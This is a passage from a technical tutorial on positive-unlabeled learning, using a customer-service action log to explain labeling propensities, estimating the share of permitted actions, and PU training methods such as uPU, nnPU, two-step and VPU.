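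The test also assumes that π is known. Overestimating π often pushed the false alarm rate above 5%, because negatives then enter the stand-in set. In the log with labels only on lookups, the result depends on the value used for π. With π = 0.4, the stand-in set is exactly the 400 lookups, the labels look random within it, and the test does not reject SCAR. With π = 0.6, the set must also include 200 actions of other kinds, none of them labeled, and the test rejects SCAR. The test can therefore tell the two companies apart only if the operator already knows π. An operator who took π from an estimator that assumes SCAR would get 0.4, and the test would not reject SCAR.

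Teisseyre and colleagues regard missing a bias as potentially more serious than correcting for one that isn't there, since SCAR methods can fail under SAR while SAR methods remain valid under SCAR. But unnecessary correction can lengthen training and reduce accuracy. With a constant propensity of 0.5, so there was no bias to correct, a SAR method took roughly 3 to 14 times as long to train as a SCAR method. It was more accurate on two of the seven data sets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. The largest loss was on the CIFAR-10 image data set, where accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.8%.

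### Weighting labels by their propensity

An operator who knows the propensity scores can correct for uneven labeling. A labeled action with propensity e stands for 1/e permitted actions, counting itself and 1/e − 1 unlabeled ones. In the log with 100 labeled lookups and 20 labeled small refunds, if the policy permits every lookup and every small refund, the propensities are 0.25 and 0.1. Dividing the label counts by these propensities gives 400 permitted lookups and 200 permitted small refunds, which are the true numbers.

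The usual correction for a biased sample, weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection, fails here because forbidden actions have no chance of being labeled. Bekker and colleagues instead count each labeled item as 1/e positives, where e is its chance of being labeled, and each unlabeled item as one negative. They also count each labeled item as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e, which is below zero, to offset the positives hidden among the unlabeled items. The 20 labeled small refunds get a total weight of 200 as positives and 20 × (1 − 10) = −180 as negatives, which cancels the 180 unlabeled small refunds. None of the 250 large refunds is labeled, so all of them still count as negatives.

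With correct propensities, the resulting estimate of a classifier's error is right on average. If the operator overestimates the propensity of small refunds as 0.25, the 20 labels count as only 80 actions, the other 120 are still treated as negatives, and the classifier still refuses small refunds. If the operator underestimates it as 0.05, the labels count as 400 small refunds in a log that contains 200. Underestimates cause larger errors, because halving a propensity adds more weight than doubling it removes.

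The best source of propensities is a selection procedure that somebody designed. Bekker and Davis give the example of a hospital with a protocol for testing people. A supervisor could review a random quarter of lookups and a random tenth of refunds and record the approvals. Permitted lookups would then have a propensity of exactly 0.25, and permitted refunds 0.1. The supervisor should also record the rejections, since they are the negative examples that positive-unlabeled data lacks.

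### Estimating propensity and class together

Most operators would have to estimate the propensities from the log. They can't do this without restrictions, because a model that gives every positive a propensity of 1, combined with a classifier that predicts which examples are labeled, fits the data perfectly. Bekker and Davis therefore let the propensity depend on only some of the features, such as those the labeler could see. Suppose staff labeled a larger share of chat requests than of email requests but otherwise chose at random. SCAR then holds within each channel, and the operator can split the log into two SCAR problems.

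Each part must also contain some items that are certain to be positive, so that the fraction of them that are labeled gives the propensity. Bekker and Davis give the example of web pages with a "buy" button, which are commercial regardless of which tags the labeler had access to.

With this kind of certainty, we can work out how many of the 200 small refunds are permitted when 20 are labeled. Suppose 80 of the 200 have a manager's approval, which guarantees that they are permitted, and staff ignored the approval when choosing what to label. If 8 of those 80 are labeled, the propensity is 0.1, and the 20 labels imply that all 200 are permitted. If all 20 labels are on approved refunds, the propensity is 0.25, and only those 80 are permitted. If no small refund is labeled, we know from the approvals that at least 80 are permitted, but we learn nothing from the labels about the other 120.

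Splitting the log becomes wasteful when many features affect labeling. Bekker and colleagues estimate the classifier and the propensity model jointly by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. Let f be the current estimate of the chance that an item is positive, based on its features, and e its current propensity. Given that the item has no label, the chance that it is positive is

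f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

With f = 0.5 and e = 0.8, this is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If the item were positive, it would probably have been labeled, so the missing label is strong evidence that it is negative. The method then refits both models using these probabilities as weights, and repeats until the estimates settle.

On eight data sets with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, the joint method ranked items significantly better than the naive classifier and two SCAR methods did. The mean squared error of its propensity estimates was below 0.1 on all but one data set. Guessing 0.5 for every item would also have kept the error below 0.1, though many of the method's errors were close to zero. In the experiments, the method was also given a list of the features that governed the labeling, which an operator might have to guess. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, warn that such estimates can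 degenerate, giving labeled items propensities near 1 and unlabeled items propensities near 0.

### Very small propensities

Suppose staff label each permitted small refund with a probability of only 1%, so each labeled refund counts as 100. On average, they would label two of the 200 in the log. But there is a 13% chance that they label none, which makes the weighted count 0, and a 32% chance that they label three or more, which makes it at least 300. The weighted count is correct on average, but it varies so widely that it is nearly useless for any single log.

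Coudray and colleagues quantified the effect. Let n be the number of items, V the VC dimension of the class of rules, and e_m a lower limit on the propensities, which they take as known for labeled items. The classifier's expected error, beyond that of the best possible rule, is then at most proportional to

√(V / (n × e_m))

Cutting the lowest propensity from 0.2 to 0.02 therefore requires a log ten times as long to keep the same guarantee. If the features leave little doubt about any item's class, the error can fall faster, roughly in proportion to V/(n × e_m), but the log must still be ten times as long. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds on the error, so a better algorithm cannot, in general, remove the need for the longer log.

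Two adjustments can limit the damage. Kumagai and colleagues raise any estimated propensity below 0.01 to 0.01, which caps the weights but undercounts the positives least likely to be labeled. Wang, Chen and colleagues divide the weights by their sum, which cancels any error that scales every propensity by the same factor. Neither adjustment helps when the propensity is zero, because there is then no label to weight. SAR methods generally exclude this case by assuming "positivity", which means that e(x) > 0 for practically all positives.

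### What recent corrections gain

Wang, Chen and colleagues added their weights to existing PU training methods and tested them on deliberately uneven labels. In one test, the positive class was even digits, and 65% of the labels fell on a single digit. The weights raised the accuracy of nnPU, a standard 2017 method, from 87.8% to 92.5%. In a test on CIFAR-10, the positive class was four kinds of vehicle, and 72% of the labels fell on one kind. The weights raised the accuracy of Dist-PU, a 2022 method, from 84.5% to 87.0%. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where the true propensities were unknown, Dist-PU gained less than one point.

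With labels spread evenly over the four kinds of vehicle, Dist-PU reached 91.9% without weights and 91.8% with them. Uneven labeling had therefore lowered the score by about 7.4 points, and weighting recovered about a third of that. Using the true propensities instead of estimates did not improve the result (86.2%). The gain from weighting shrank to 1.4 points when one kind had 86% of the labels and two others had only 2% and 4%.

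Kumagai and colleagues also use a confidence score for each labeled item, which is how likely the item is to be positive. Because Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × Pr(y = 1 | x), dividing the estimated chance of a label by the confidence gives the propensity, e(x). They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive is ranked above a random negative. On handwritten digits their method scored 0.898, against 0.883 for a similar method that assumes SCAR. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 0.864 and 0.862, and on photographs of house numbers the SCAR method scored slightly higher.

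Even these gains depended on a lot of labeled data, since the confidence scores in the main experiments came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled items. When human annotators provided the scores instead, the method did about as well as the best alternatives. If every demonstrated action is certainly permitted, all the scores equal 1 and add no information to the labels.

### Questions to ask about the labels

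An operator can learn more from the people who made the labels than from any of these tests, starting with who they were and what they were able to do. A trainee whose account caps refunds at $50 cannot demonstrate a larger one, so the absence of larger refunds is due to the software and isn't evidence of what the policy allows.

The operator also needs to know which pool the labeled actions came from. If they came from a separate training system, the operator should ask which requests that system could generate. If supervisors labeled actions within the live log, the operator should return those actions to the pool before treating it as a sample of traffic. Wang, Wu and colleagues showed that without this step, the usual estimate of a classifier's error is biased, and a longer log does not reduce the bias.

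Finally, the operator should list the kinds of action that are common in the log but have few or no labels, and ask whether staff would have had any chance to label each one if it were permitted. If not, the operator has to consult the policy or have someone review a random sample of those actions. Reviewing twenty small refunds would be enough to tell the two companies apart, because a supervisor would approve all of them at the first company and none at the second.

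## Estimating the share of positives in the unlabeled data

Suppose the operator has checked how the demonstrations were collected and is satisfied that they are a random sample of permitted actions (SCAR). Staff recorded the 120 demonstrations separately from the log, so the unlabeled pool is the whole log of 1,000 actions. Many PU training methods require the class prior π, the share of the pool that is permitted, which the operator still doesn't know. Statisticians call the task of estimating π mixture proportion estimation.

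The pool mixes two distributions. If P_U describes the actions in the pool, P_+ the permitted ones and P_− the forbidden ones, then

P_U = πP_+ + (1 − π)P_−

We can estimate P_U from the log and P_+ from the demonstrations, both with some sampling error. π and P_− remain unknown, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose someone claims that only 300 of the logged actions are permitted. Two thirds of the demonstrations are lookups, so the 300 would be 200 lookups and 100 small refunds. The forbidden class would then contain the other 200 lookups and 100 small refunds, along with every large refund and deletion. This account fits the data as well as the true one, and it would be correct if the policy depended on something the log omits. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) explains that moving part of the positive class into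 the negative class gives another valid mixture with a smaller π.

### The largest share the data allow

The data put an upper limit on the share of permitted actions. If 700 of the logged actions were permitted, about 467 of them would be lookups, but the log has only 400.

The same reasoning works for any region A, meaning any set of actions that the features can pick out. The permitted actions in A make up a share πP_+(A) of the pool, which cannot exceed the share P_U(A) that all actions in A make up. Dividing by P_+(A) gives a limit on π, and the lowest of these limits is the largest admissible value:

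π_max = minimum over A of P_U(A) / P_+(A)

For lookups the ratio is 0.40/0.667 = 0.6, and for small refunds it is 0.20/0.333 = 0.6. Large refunds do not limit π, because they never appear in the demonstrations. The data are therefore consistent with any π from 0 to 0.6. The standard estimators all estimate the top of this range, so using them requires a reason to believe that the true π is 0.6.

Dividing the mixture equation by P_+(A) shows what that reason has to be:

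P_U(A) / P_+(A) = π + (1 − π) × P_−(A) / P_+(A)

The lowest ratio equals π only if the last term can be brought down to zero, which requires regions where forbidden actions are vanishingly rare compared with permitted ones. Gilles Blanchard and colleagues proposed this condition, called irreducibility, in 2010. It requires that the negative distribution not be a mixture that contains the positive one. Irreducibility rules out the account with 300 permitted actions, because the forbidden class in that account contained a scaled-down copy of the permitted class.

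A stronger condition requires a region that holds only positives, called an anchor set. Lookups are an anchor set in the running example. If positives and negatives follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, irreducibility holds without an anchor set, because the share of negatives falls toward zero far out in the positives' tail but never reaches it. Bekker and Davis list a still stronger assumption, that the two classes don't overlap at all. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that under irreducibility alone an estimate can approach the truth arbitrarily slowly, whereas stronger conditions let the error shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

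Now suppose irreducibility fails. Of the 400 forbidden actions, 50 are lookups of another customer's order instead of deletions. The log doesn't record whose order was looked up or how much was refunded, so permitted and forbidden lookups look alike, as do small and large refunds. Lookups now make up 45% of the pool and give a ratio of 0.45/0.667 = 0.675. Refunds give 0.45/0.333 = 1.35. The minimum is therefore 0.675, although π is still 0.6, and a longer log would not correct the error. If the log did record refund amounts, small refunds would still give the correct estimate of 0.6, because the method needs only one pure region.

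Sampling error can also make the minimum too low. Suppose one narrow kind of action makes up 1% of permitted actions, and the log contains 6 of them. On average, 1.2 of the 120 demonstrations are of this kind, but there is a 12% chance of three or more. With three, the ratio is 0.006/0.025 = 0.24. An operator who compared dozens of such narrow regions and took the lowest ratio would almost certainly report a π that is far too low. Estimators differ largely in how they search for a pure region while avoiding regions whose ratio is low by chance.

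### Averaging a classifier's scores

Elkan and Noto's estimator does not look for a region at all. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict whether an action is labeled, with scores that are accurate probabilities.
2. Average its scores over labeled actions kept out of training. The average estimates the label frequency c.
3. Convert c to π.

The data contain 120 demonstrations and 1,000 logged actions. Of the 480 lookups, 80 are labeled, as are 40 of the 240 small refunds. A perfect classifier gives both a score of 1/6, so c is 1/6. The 120 demonstrations are therefore a sixth of all permitted actions, so there are 720 permitted actions in total. Of these, 600 are in the log, so π = 0.6.

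The average is correct only if every labeled action lies in a region without negatives. If small and large refunds look alike, the score for refunds drops to 40/490, or 0.08, and the average drops to 0.138. The estimate of π becomes 0.75, even though the lookups still contain no negatives and the lowest ratio is still 0.6. Adding the 50 forbidden lookups raises the estimate to 0.82. Overlap between the classes therefore makes the method overestimate π, as dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*.

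The method takes little compute because it trains only one classifier, but small errors in c become larger errors in π. If the average were 0.15 instead of 0.167, π would be 0.68 instead of 0.6. Published errors in c can therefore look misleadingly small, and dos Reis and colleagues recommend judging estimators by their error in π.

### Subtracting the positives from the pool

Kernel mean embedding tests each candidate value of π by removing permitted actions equal to that share of the pool and checking whether the remainder is possible. At π = 0.5, the log would have 67 lookups, 33 small refunds and the 400 forbidden actions left, which is possible. At π = 0.7, it would have minus 67 lookups left, so 0.7 is too high.

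Actions can't be counted by type like this when their features are continuous, so the method uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two items are, to represent each distribution as a point in a space with very many dimensions. It then measures how far the remainder lies from the points that genuine distributions can occupy. This distance stays near zero for candidate shares up to π_max and grows beyond that, so the estimate is the share at which the distance starts to rise. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2016) propose two versions, KM1 and KM2, which use different thresholds for how steep the rise must be. The KM1 threshold comes from theory and the KM2 threshold from experiments.

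The guarantees for this method assume an anchor set. Without one, the method overestimates π, because it estimates π_max. It compares items in pairs, so doubling the length of the log roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Garg and colleagues say that the method performs poorly when items have many features.

An older approach scales the positive distribution until it matches the pool as closely as possible. When the classes overlap, the closest match can exceed the pool in places, as if there were more permitted lookups than lookups in total. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a penalty that excludes such matches and credits it with removing the systematic overestimation. The penalty can lower the estimate to π_max, but if no region contains only positives, π_max is still higher than π, and the penalty cannot correct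 that difference.

### Searching for a pure region

Tree induction for c estimation (TIcE), which Bekker and Davis published in 2018, searches directly for an anchor set. In a region that holds only permitted actions, the share of labeled items equals c. Forbidden actions can only lower that share, so the region with the highest share gives the best estimate of c. TIcE starts with all the data, splits it on one feature at a time, and continues with the most promising part. If it splits the running example by action type, it finds the lookups, where 80 of 480 items are labeled, and estimates π = 0.6. The estimate is the same when small and large refunds look alike.

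Searching for the region with the highest share tends to select one where the share is high by chance, which would make c too high and π too low. TIcE guards against this by choosing the region with one part of the data and estimating c with the rest. It also subtracts a margin for sampling error from the estimate of c, which raises the estimate of π. In experiments by dos Reis and colleagues, ExTIcE, a version with a wider search, overestimated π in 75% of cases, and they suspect the margin is too large. They also tried splitting at random without a margin and found no statistically significant difference from TIcE.

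The original paper stated that TIcE's running time grows in proportion to the number of items times the number of features. Dos Reis and colleagues say this is too optimistic, and that the time can grow with the square of the number of items.

### Letting a classifier choose the region

Splitting on single features works badly for images or text, where no one feature marks out a pure region. Best bin estimation, by Garg and colleagues, trains a classifier to tell the positives from the pool, then uses it to score held-out items from both groups. For each threshold, it divides the share of pool items scoring above the threshold by the share of positives scoring above it. It uses the ratio at the best threshold as its estimate.

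The method works even if the classifier's scores aren't accurate probabilities, as long as some threshold excludes the negatives while a fair number of positives still pass it. If a few negatives pass, the estimate is too high by (1 − π) times the ratio of the share of negatives above the threshold to the share of positives above it. Raising the threshold usually reduces this excess but leaves fewer positives to count, so the estimate becomes noisier. The method balances the excess against the noise by choosing the threshold that gives the lowest estimate after adding a margin for sampling error, which is larger when few positives remain.

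Garg and colleagues give a formula for the sampling error that holds at every threshold at once. Suppose the operator holds out half the data (60 demonstrations and 500 logged actions) and the classifier separates the classes perfectly. The formula then gives an error of up to 0.17 around 0.6, with 90% confidence. Such formulas tend to overstate the error, but most of it here comes from having only 60 demonstrations, which a longer log would not fix.

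The method takes as much computation as training the classifier, which can be of any kind, including a deep network. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate the class prior for its own training method.

dos Reis and colleagues proposed a simpler relative, the passive-aggressive threshold (PAT). It scores items by their distance from the positives, using no pool, and sets a threshold that a known share of positives passes. If a quarter of positives pass and 15% of the log does, the estimate is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The calculation assumes that no negatives pass. Because the scoring rule doesn't depend on the pool, the operator can apply it to each new log without retraining.

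### How the estimators compare

dos Reis and colleagues ran several of these methods on ten data sets, including insect recordings, handwritten letters and wines. They varied the true share of positives in the pool from 0% to 100% and used at most 500 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled items. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 percentage points.

| Method | Average error on each data set (points) | Total time on each data set (seconds) |
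|---|---|---|
| Elkan-Noto | 8.0 to 50.0 | 0.8 to 20 |
| KM1 | 5.5 to 25.4 | 15 to 241, with KM2 |
| KM2 | 8.8 to 26.4 | 15 to 241, with KM1 |
| TIcE | 7.9 to 21.7 | 2 to 24 |
| ExTIcE | 3.2 to 13.1 | 45 to 340 |
| PAT | 2.0 to 8.9 | 1 to 3 |

The testers developed ExTIcE and PAT themselves, and they ran the tests before best bin estimation existed. Elkan and Noto's method depended heavily on one setting of its classifier. One common default gave an error of 50.0 points on handwritten digits and 8.0 on handwritten letters, while another gave 10.6 and 49.0. Without true labels, an operator could not easily tell which default was failing.

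PAT's low averages also hide a serious weakness. When the testers used a single kind of insect that closely resembled the positives as the negative class, PAT's average estimate was 99.7% regardless of the true share, an error of 50 points. ExTIcE's error on the same data was 7.7 points, because it could find a region where the two insects differed. The same problem could arise in a permission log if most of the forbidden actions in a month closely resembled permitted ones.

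### When no region is pure

Zhu and colleagues describe several practical problems in which irreducibility fails. A detector looking for a radioactive source also picks up background radiation at every energy the source emits. A retailer can't name any type of customer who is certain to buy. Irreducibility also fails for permitted actions whenever permission depends on something the log doesn't record, such as whether the caller proved their identity.

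Regrouping, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022, creates a pure region by taking a small part of the pool that closely resembles the positives and counting everything in it as positive. In the log where π_max was 0.675, regrouping all 450 lookups would count the 50 forbidden ones as permitted, so the redefined permitted class would have 650 members and the estimate would fall to 0.65. Regrouping only a tenth of the lookups, 45 actions of which 5 are forbidden, would lower it to 0.605, but an estimate based on so few actions would be noisy. Regrouping reduces the bias without removing it, so the method does not converge to the true value, as Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) note in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*.

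Zhu and colleagues remove the bias with outside knowledge. Suppose a reviewer establishes that 8 in 9 lookups are permitted. The operator discards each logged lookup with probability 1/9, which leaves about 400 lookups in a log of 950. An ordinary estimator applied to the reduced log gives (400/950)/0.667 = 0.632. Multiplying by 0.95, the share of the log that was kept, gives 0.6. If the reviewer knows only that at most 95% of lookups are permitted, the same procedure gives 0.64, which is closer to 0.6 than the original estimate of 0.675. Using any valid upper limit on the permitted share does not increase the long-run bias.

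Hirose and colleagues assume, instead of irreducibility, that two features are unrelated within one class. For example, the hour of day might be unrelated to the length of the customer's message among forbidden actions. Their method subtracts a candidate share of positives from the pool and checks whether the two features are uncorrelated in what remains. If the share is wrong, some correlation usually remains.

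They compared this method with three others on data without a pure region, which they created by moving 20% of the positives into the negative class. Each run used 2,000 positives and 2,000 unlabeled items, and the true share of positives among the unlabeled items was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. DEDPUL, from 2020, estimates this share, π, from the distribution of a classifier's scores.

| Average error in π | Hirose and colleagues | Elkan-Noto | KM2 | DEDPUL |
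|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| Shuttle | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.152 | 0.117 |
| Wine | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.129 | 0.077 |
| Dry beans | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

The comparison favors the new method because the testers shuffled the features to make its assumption true. The other three columns are more useful to an operator because they show that standard methods can be off by 3 to 15 points when no region is pure. On unshuffled data about breast tumors and dry beans, the new method's average error was between 0.018 and 0.050, but the testers had used true labels to find pairs of unrelated features.

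Unlike irreducibility, the new assumption can be tested without labels. In simulations with two pools, one 80% positive and the other 20%, the test detected a correlation of 0.2 in 57% of runs with 500 items per pool and in 99% of runs with 2,000.

### Reporting a range

The upper and lower ends of the estimate rest on different evidence, which a single number does not show. If the demonstrations are a random sample of permitted actions, π cannot exceed the ratio for any region, whether or not the region is pure, so the upper end needs only an allowance for sampling error. The lower end also depends on how pure the region is, which cannot be determined from the data.

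Suppose the operator decides in advance to use lookups. The ratio is 0.6, and the usual 95% interval for samples of this size runs from 0.51 to 0.69. A reviewer then checks 40 random lookups from the log and finds that all of them are permitted, so we can say with 95% confidence that at least 93% of lookups are permitted. Since π equals the ratio times the share of the region that is permitted, the lower end of the interval becomes 0.51 × 0.93, about 0.47. The operator should report a range of 0.47 to 0.69.

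Running several estimators does not replace the review, because most of them estimate π_max and so can agree closely while all being too high. If two methods tend to err upward for different reasons, taking the lower estimate can help. When dos Reis and colleagues did this with ExTIcE and PAT, the error on the insect data on which PAT had failed fell from 50 points to 7.6.

A reviewer who has time to check 100 actions should instead draw them at random from the whole log. If 60 are permitted, the 95% interval for the permitted share is 0.50 to 0.70. That is about as narrow as the interval from the lookups, and this method doesn't require randomly selected demonstrations or a pure region.

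The range also goes out of date as requests change. In *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025) estimate the share of positives in a new pool, where that share may differ from the original population's. They use kernel embeddings and give a computable bound on the error. Their setting allows the balance between permitted and forbidden actions to shift, but a new kind of forbidden action would change the forbidden class itself, and the operator would need a fresh review.

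The operator can then train one classifier with π set to 0.47 and another with π set to 0.69. If both classify an action the same way, the uncertainty about π doesn't affect the result. A person who knows the policy should decide any action that the two classify differently.

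## Training a classifier on positive and unlabeled data

The operator can use an estimate of π to work out how many actions in the pool are permitted, but not which ones. To find them, a PU method can adjust the scores of a trained classifier, change the training objective, or assign provisional labels to the pool and train on those.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest method is the correction described at the start, which takes a classifier trained to predict whether an example is labeled and divides its scores by the label frequency c. If c = 0.2 and 15% of refunds of a certain kind are labeled, a refund of that kind has a 0.15/0.2 = 75% chance of being permitted.

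For an unlabeled refund of this kind, the earlier formula for unlabeled items gives a slightly lower chance of being permitted, 0.6/0.85, or 71%. The operator can use this figure to train a second classifier by entering each such refund in the training set twice, once as permitted with a weight of 0.71 and once as forbidden with a weight of 0.29. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) describes this kind of duplication as an early way of using the class prior.

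Both versions need scores that are accurate probabilities. If c is 0.2, dividing a score of 0.25 by c gives an impossible probability of 125%, so the classifier fits poorly, c is too low, or staff labeled some kinds of action more often than others. A flexible network can fail more badly by memorizing which 120 actions carry labels, scoring those near 1 and everything else near 0. Permitted actions without labels would then score near 0, and dividing by c would leave them there.

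Biased learning treats the pool as negative but penalizes mistakes on labeled actions more heavily, and the result depends on the weights. Bekker and Davis discuss a form of logistic regression that weights labeled items by the unlabeled share of the data (here 0.88) and unlabeled items by the labeled share (0.12). This is equivalent to lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.12, but the correct cutoff is 0.1. The classifier therefore accepts an action only if its chance of being permitted is at least π, which is 60% here. If the policy permitted 90% of actions, the threshold would be 90%. The error disappears if the two classes are equally common or do not overlap.

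### Rewriting the risk

A loss penalizes a classifier's score for an item according to the item's true label, and the classifier's risk is its average loss over the population. Training on fully labeled data minimizes an estimate of this risk. The unbiased PU method (uPU) estimates the same risk from demonstrations and an unlabeled pool.

Suppose staff recorded the 120 demonstrations separately, so the pool is the whole log. The operator can measure three averages:

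- a, the loss on demonstrations when their label is "permitted"
- b, the loss on demonstrations when their label is "forbidden"
- u, the loss on the pool when every label is "forbidden"

The risk has a part from permitted actions, πa, and a part from forbidden actions, (1 − π)n, where n is the average loss on forbidden actions. The operator cannot measure n directly. But the pool is a mixture of the two classes, so u = πb + (1 − π)n. Rearranging gives (1 − π)n = u − πb, and therefore

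risk = πa + (u − πb)

We can check this on the running example with a classifier that accepts lookups and large refunds and refuses everything else. Each mistake counts as a loss of 1. The classifier refuses a third of the demonstrations, so a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. It accepts 650 of the 1,000 logged actions, so u = 0.65. With π = 0.6, the risk is 0.2 + (0.65 − 0.4) = 0.45. The true risk is also 0.45, because of the 1,000 actions, the classifier refuses 200 permitted ones and accepts 250 forbidden ones.

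The formula relies on the demonstrations being a random sample of permitted actions. Suppose all 120 demonstrations are lookups, and a classifier accepts only lookups. Then a = 0, b = 1 and u = 0.4, so the estimated risk is −0.2. The true risk is 0.2, because the classifier refuses 200 permitted refunds. Zavitsanos and Paliouras give the error in the estimated risk as π times the covariance, over permitted actions, between an action's relative chance of being labeled and the difference between its losses under the two labels. The error is zero under SCAR, and changing the loss function does not remove it in general.

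Counting mistakes works for evaluation but not for training, because a small change in the network usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show how to improve the network. Training therefore uses a smoother loss. For some losses, including the sigmoid loss, the penalties under the two labels always add up to 1. Then b = 1 − a, and the risk becomes 2πa + u − π, so training is an ordinary task of separating demonstrations from the pool, with a weight of 2π on the demonstrations. These losses are never convex, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* that the logistic loss and a few others make the problem convex if the model is linear, and training can then find the best solution.

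An error in π has no effect on some classifiers and a large effect on others. With the weight of 2π, training favors accepting a kind of action if its share of the pool, divided by its share of the demonstrations, is below 2π. This ratio is 0.6 for lookups and small refunds, so training correctly favors accepting them at any π above 0.3. If the log omits refund amounts, small and large refunds look alike. The ratio for refunds is then 1.35, and only 44% of them are permitted. With π at 0.6, the classifier refuses all refunds. With π at 0.69, the upper end of the range in the previous section, it accepts them all and makes 250 false permits.

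### Keeping the estimate above zero

The average loss on forbidden actions cannot be negative, so the true value of u − πb cannot be negative either, but its estimate can. For example, if π = 0.6, the pool loss u is 0.9, and the loss b on the demonstrations under the "forbidden" label is 2, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.3.

With the logistic loss, b is about 2 when the network gives each demonstration an 86% chance of being permitted, and about 6.9 when it gives each a 99.9% chance. If the network also raised its scores for similar actions in the pool, u would rise and offset the change. A flexible network can avoid raising those scores by memorizing details of the demonstrations, such as the exact wording of a customer's message. It can then lower the estimated risk without limit by becoming more confident that the 120 demonstrated actions are permitted.

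Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive class. They trained a network on 100 positives and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Under uPU the training risk kept falling and went below zero. The network's test risk was at first lower than that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but it ended up higher. This happened even though the experiment used the sigmoid loss, which never exceeds 1.

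Their correction, non-negative PU learning (nnPU), replaces the impossible values with zero:

risk = πa + max(0, u − πb)

The training loop works on small batches:

1. Shuffle the demonstrations and the pool, and divide both into batches.
2. For each batch, compute r = u − πb.
3. If r is at least −β, adjust the network to reduce πa + r, as in uPU.
4. If r is below −β, adjust the network to raise r, with the step size multiplied by γ.
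5. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.

The tolerance β is zero or a small positive number, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The fourth step partly undoes the network's overfitting to the batch. On the digits, nnPU had the lowest test risk of the three methods at the end of training.

A tolerance makes sense because estimates of r are noisy on small batches. Suppose a fixed classifier has a true r of 0.1 and the loss never exceeds 1. The bound in Kiryo and colleagues limits the chance of a negative estimate to 0.7% on a sample of 120 demonstrations and 1,000 logged actions, but only to 61% on a batch of 12 demonstrations and 100 logged actions.

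A clearly negative r on a large held-out sample, however, means that π is too high or that staff did not select the demonstrations at random. If each mistake counts as 1, u is the share of the pool that the classifier accepts and b is the share of demonstrations it accepts. Requiring u − πb to be at least zero then gives the upper limit on π from the previous section. When r is negative, nnPU reports zero instead, which hides the problem.

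*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) criticizes both uPU and nnPU for penalizing negatives too little. A permission classifier with this flaw would probably permit actions that it should forbid.

### Picking out likely negatives

Two-step methods look for items in the unlabeled pool that are almost certainly negative, then train an ordinary classifier on those and the labeled positives. In one such method, the operator moves some of the demonstrations, which are known to be permitted, into the pool as "spies". The operator then trains a simple classifier that treats the whole pool as forbidden, and uses it to score each action by how permitted it looks. Any unlabeled action that scores below every spy counts as a reliable negative.

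If the 12 spies are a random sample of permitted actions, a permitted action hidden in the log has a 1 in 13 chance of scoring below all of them. About 46 of the log's 600 permitted actions would then be wrongly labeled "reliable negatives". Using 60 spies would reduce that to about 10, but would leave only 60 demonstrations for training.

Bekker and Davis list many other ways to choose negatives. One method finds features that occur more often in the positives than in the pool, and treats items with none of these features as negatives. Another clusters all the items and treats those in clusters without any positives as negatives.

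The second step often repeats. An iterative support vector machine trains on the positives and the reliable negatives, adds to the negatives every unlabeled item it classifies as negative, and trains again. More rounds do not always help, so some versions stop when the classifier rejects more than 5% of the labeled positives (here, more than 6 demonstrations).

Two-step methods assume separability, meaning that some rule in the hypothesis class divides the two classes perfectly, and smoothness, meaning that similar items have similar chances of being positive. Together these imply that positives resemble the labeled examples and negatives look very different from them. Permissions often don't fit this pattern. A $51 refund may be forbidden when a $49 refund is permitted, and a forbidden lookup of another customer's order may differ from a permitted lookup in a single field. A permitted action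 can also be unlike anything staff demonstrated.

Suppose the demonstrated refunds were all for lost parcels, and the policy also permits refunds for duplicate charges. The duplicate-charge refunds lie far from every demonstration, so the first round marks them as forbidden. The next classifier learns to treat the word "charged" as evidence that a refund is forbidden, and rejects some lost-parcel refunds whose messages contain it. These are added to the negatives too, and an iterative method that never removes an item from that set cannot correct the mistake. The 5% rule may not stop the iteration, because the classifier can still accept all the demonstrations.

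Later methods give each unlabeled item a pseudo-label, a provisional label that training can revise. Revision doesn't help if the classifier's errors keep confirming a wrong label. Sevetlidis, Pavlidis and Gasteratos (2025), in *Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere*, warn that early mistakes that label negatives as positives can cascade in this way. In a permission log, such a cascade would label more forbidden actions as permitted. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives*, divide current methods into those that estimate the risk directly and those that use pseudo-labels, and propose a framework that combines the two.

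### Training without a class prior

The variational method VPU, from 2020, does not ask the operator for π. It looks for scores that turn the pool into a copy of the positives. If each logged action counts in proportion to its chance of being permitted, the forbidden actions drop out and the rest has the same mix as the demonstrations. Training minimizes

ln(average score over the pool) − average of ln(score) over the demonstrations

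In the running example, scoring lookups and small refunds 1 and everything else 0 gives ln 0.6 − 0, or −0.51. Scoring everything 1 gives 0, which is worse. Lowering the score of small refunds to 0.01 gives 0.62, which is worse still, because a third of the demonstrations are small refunds.

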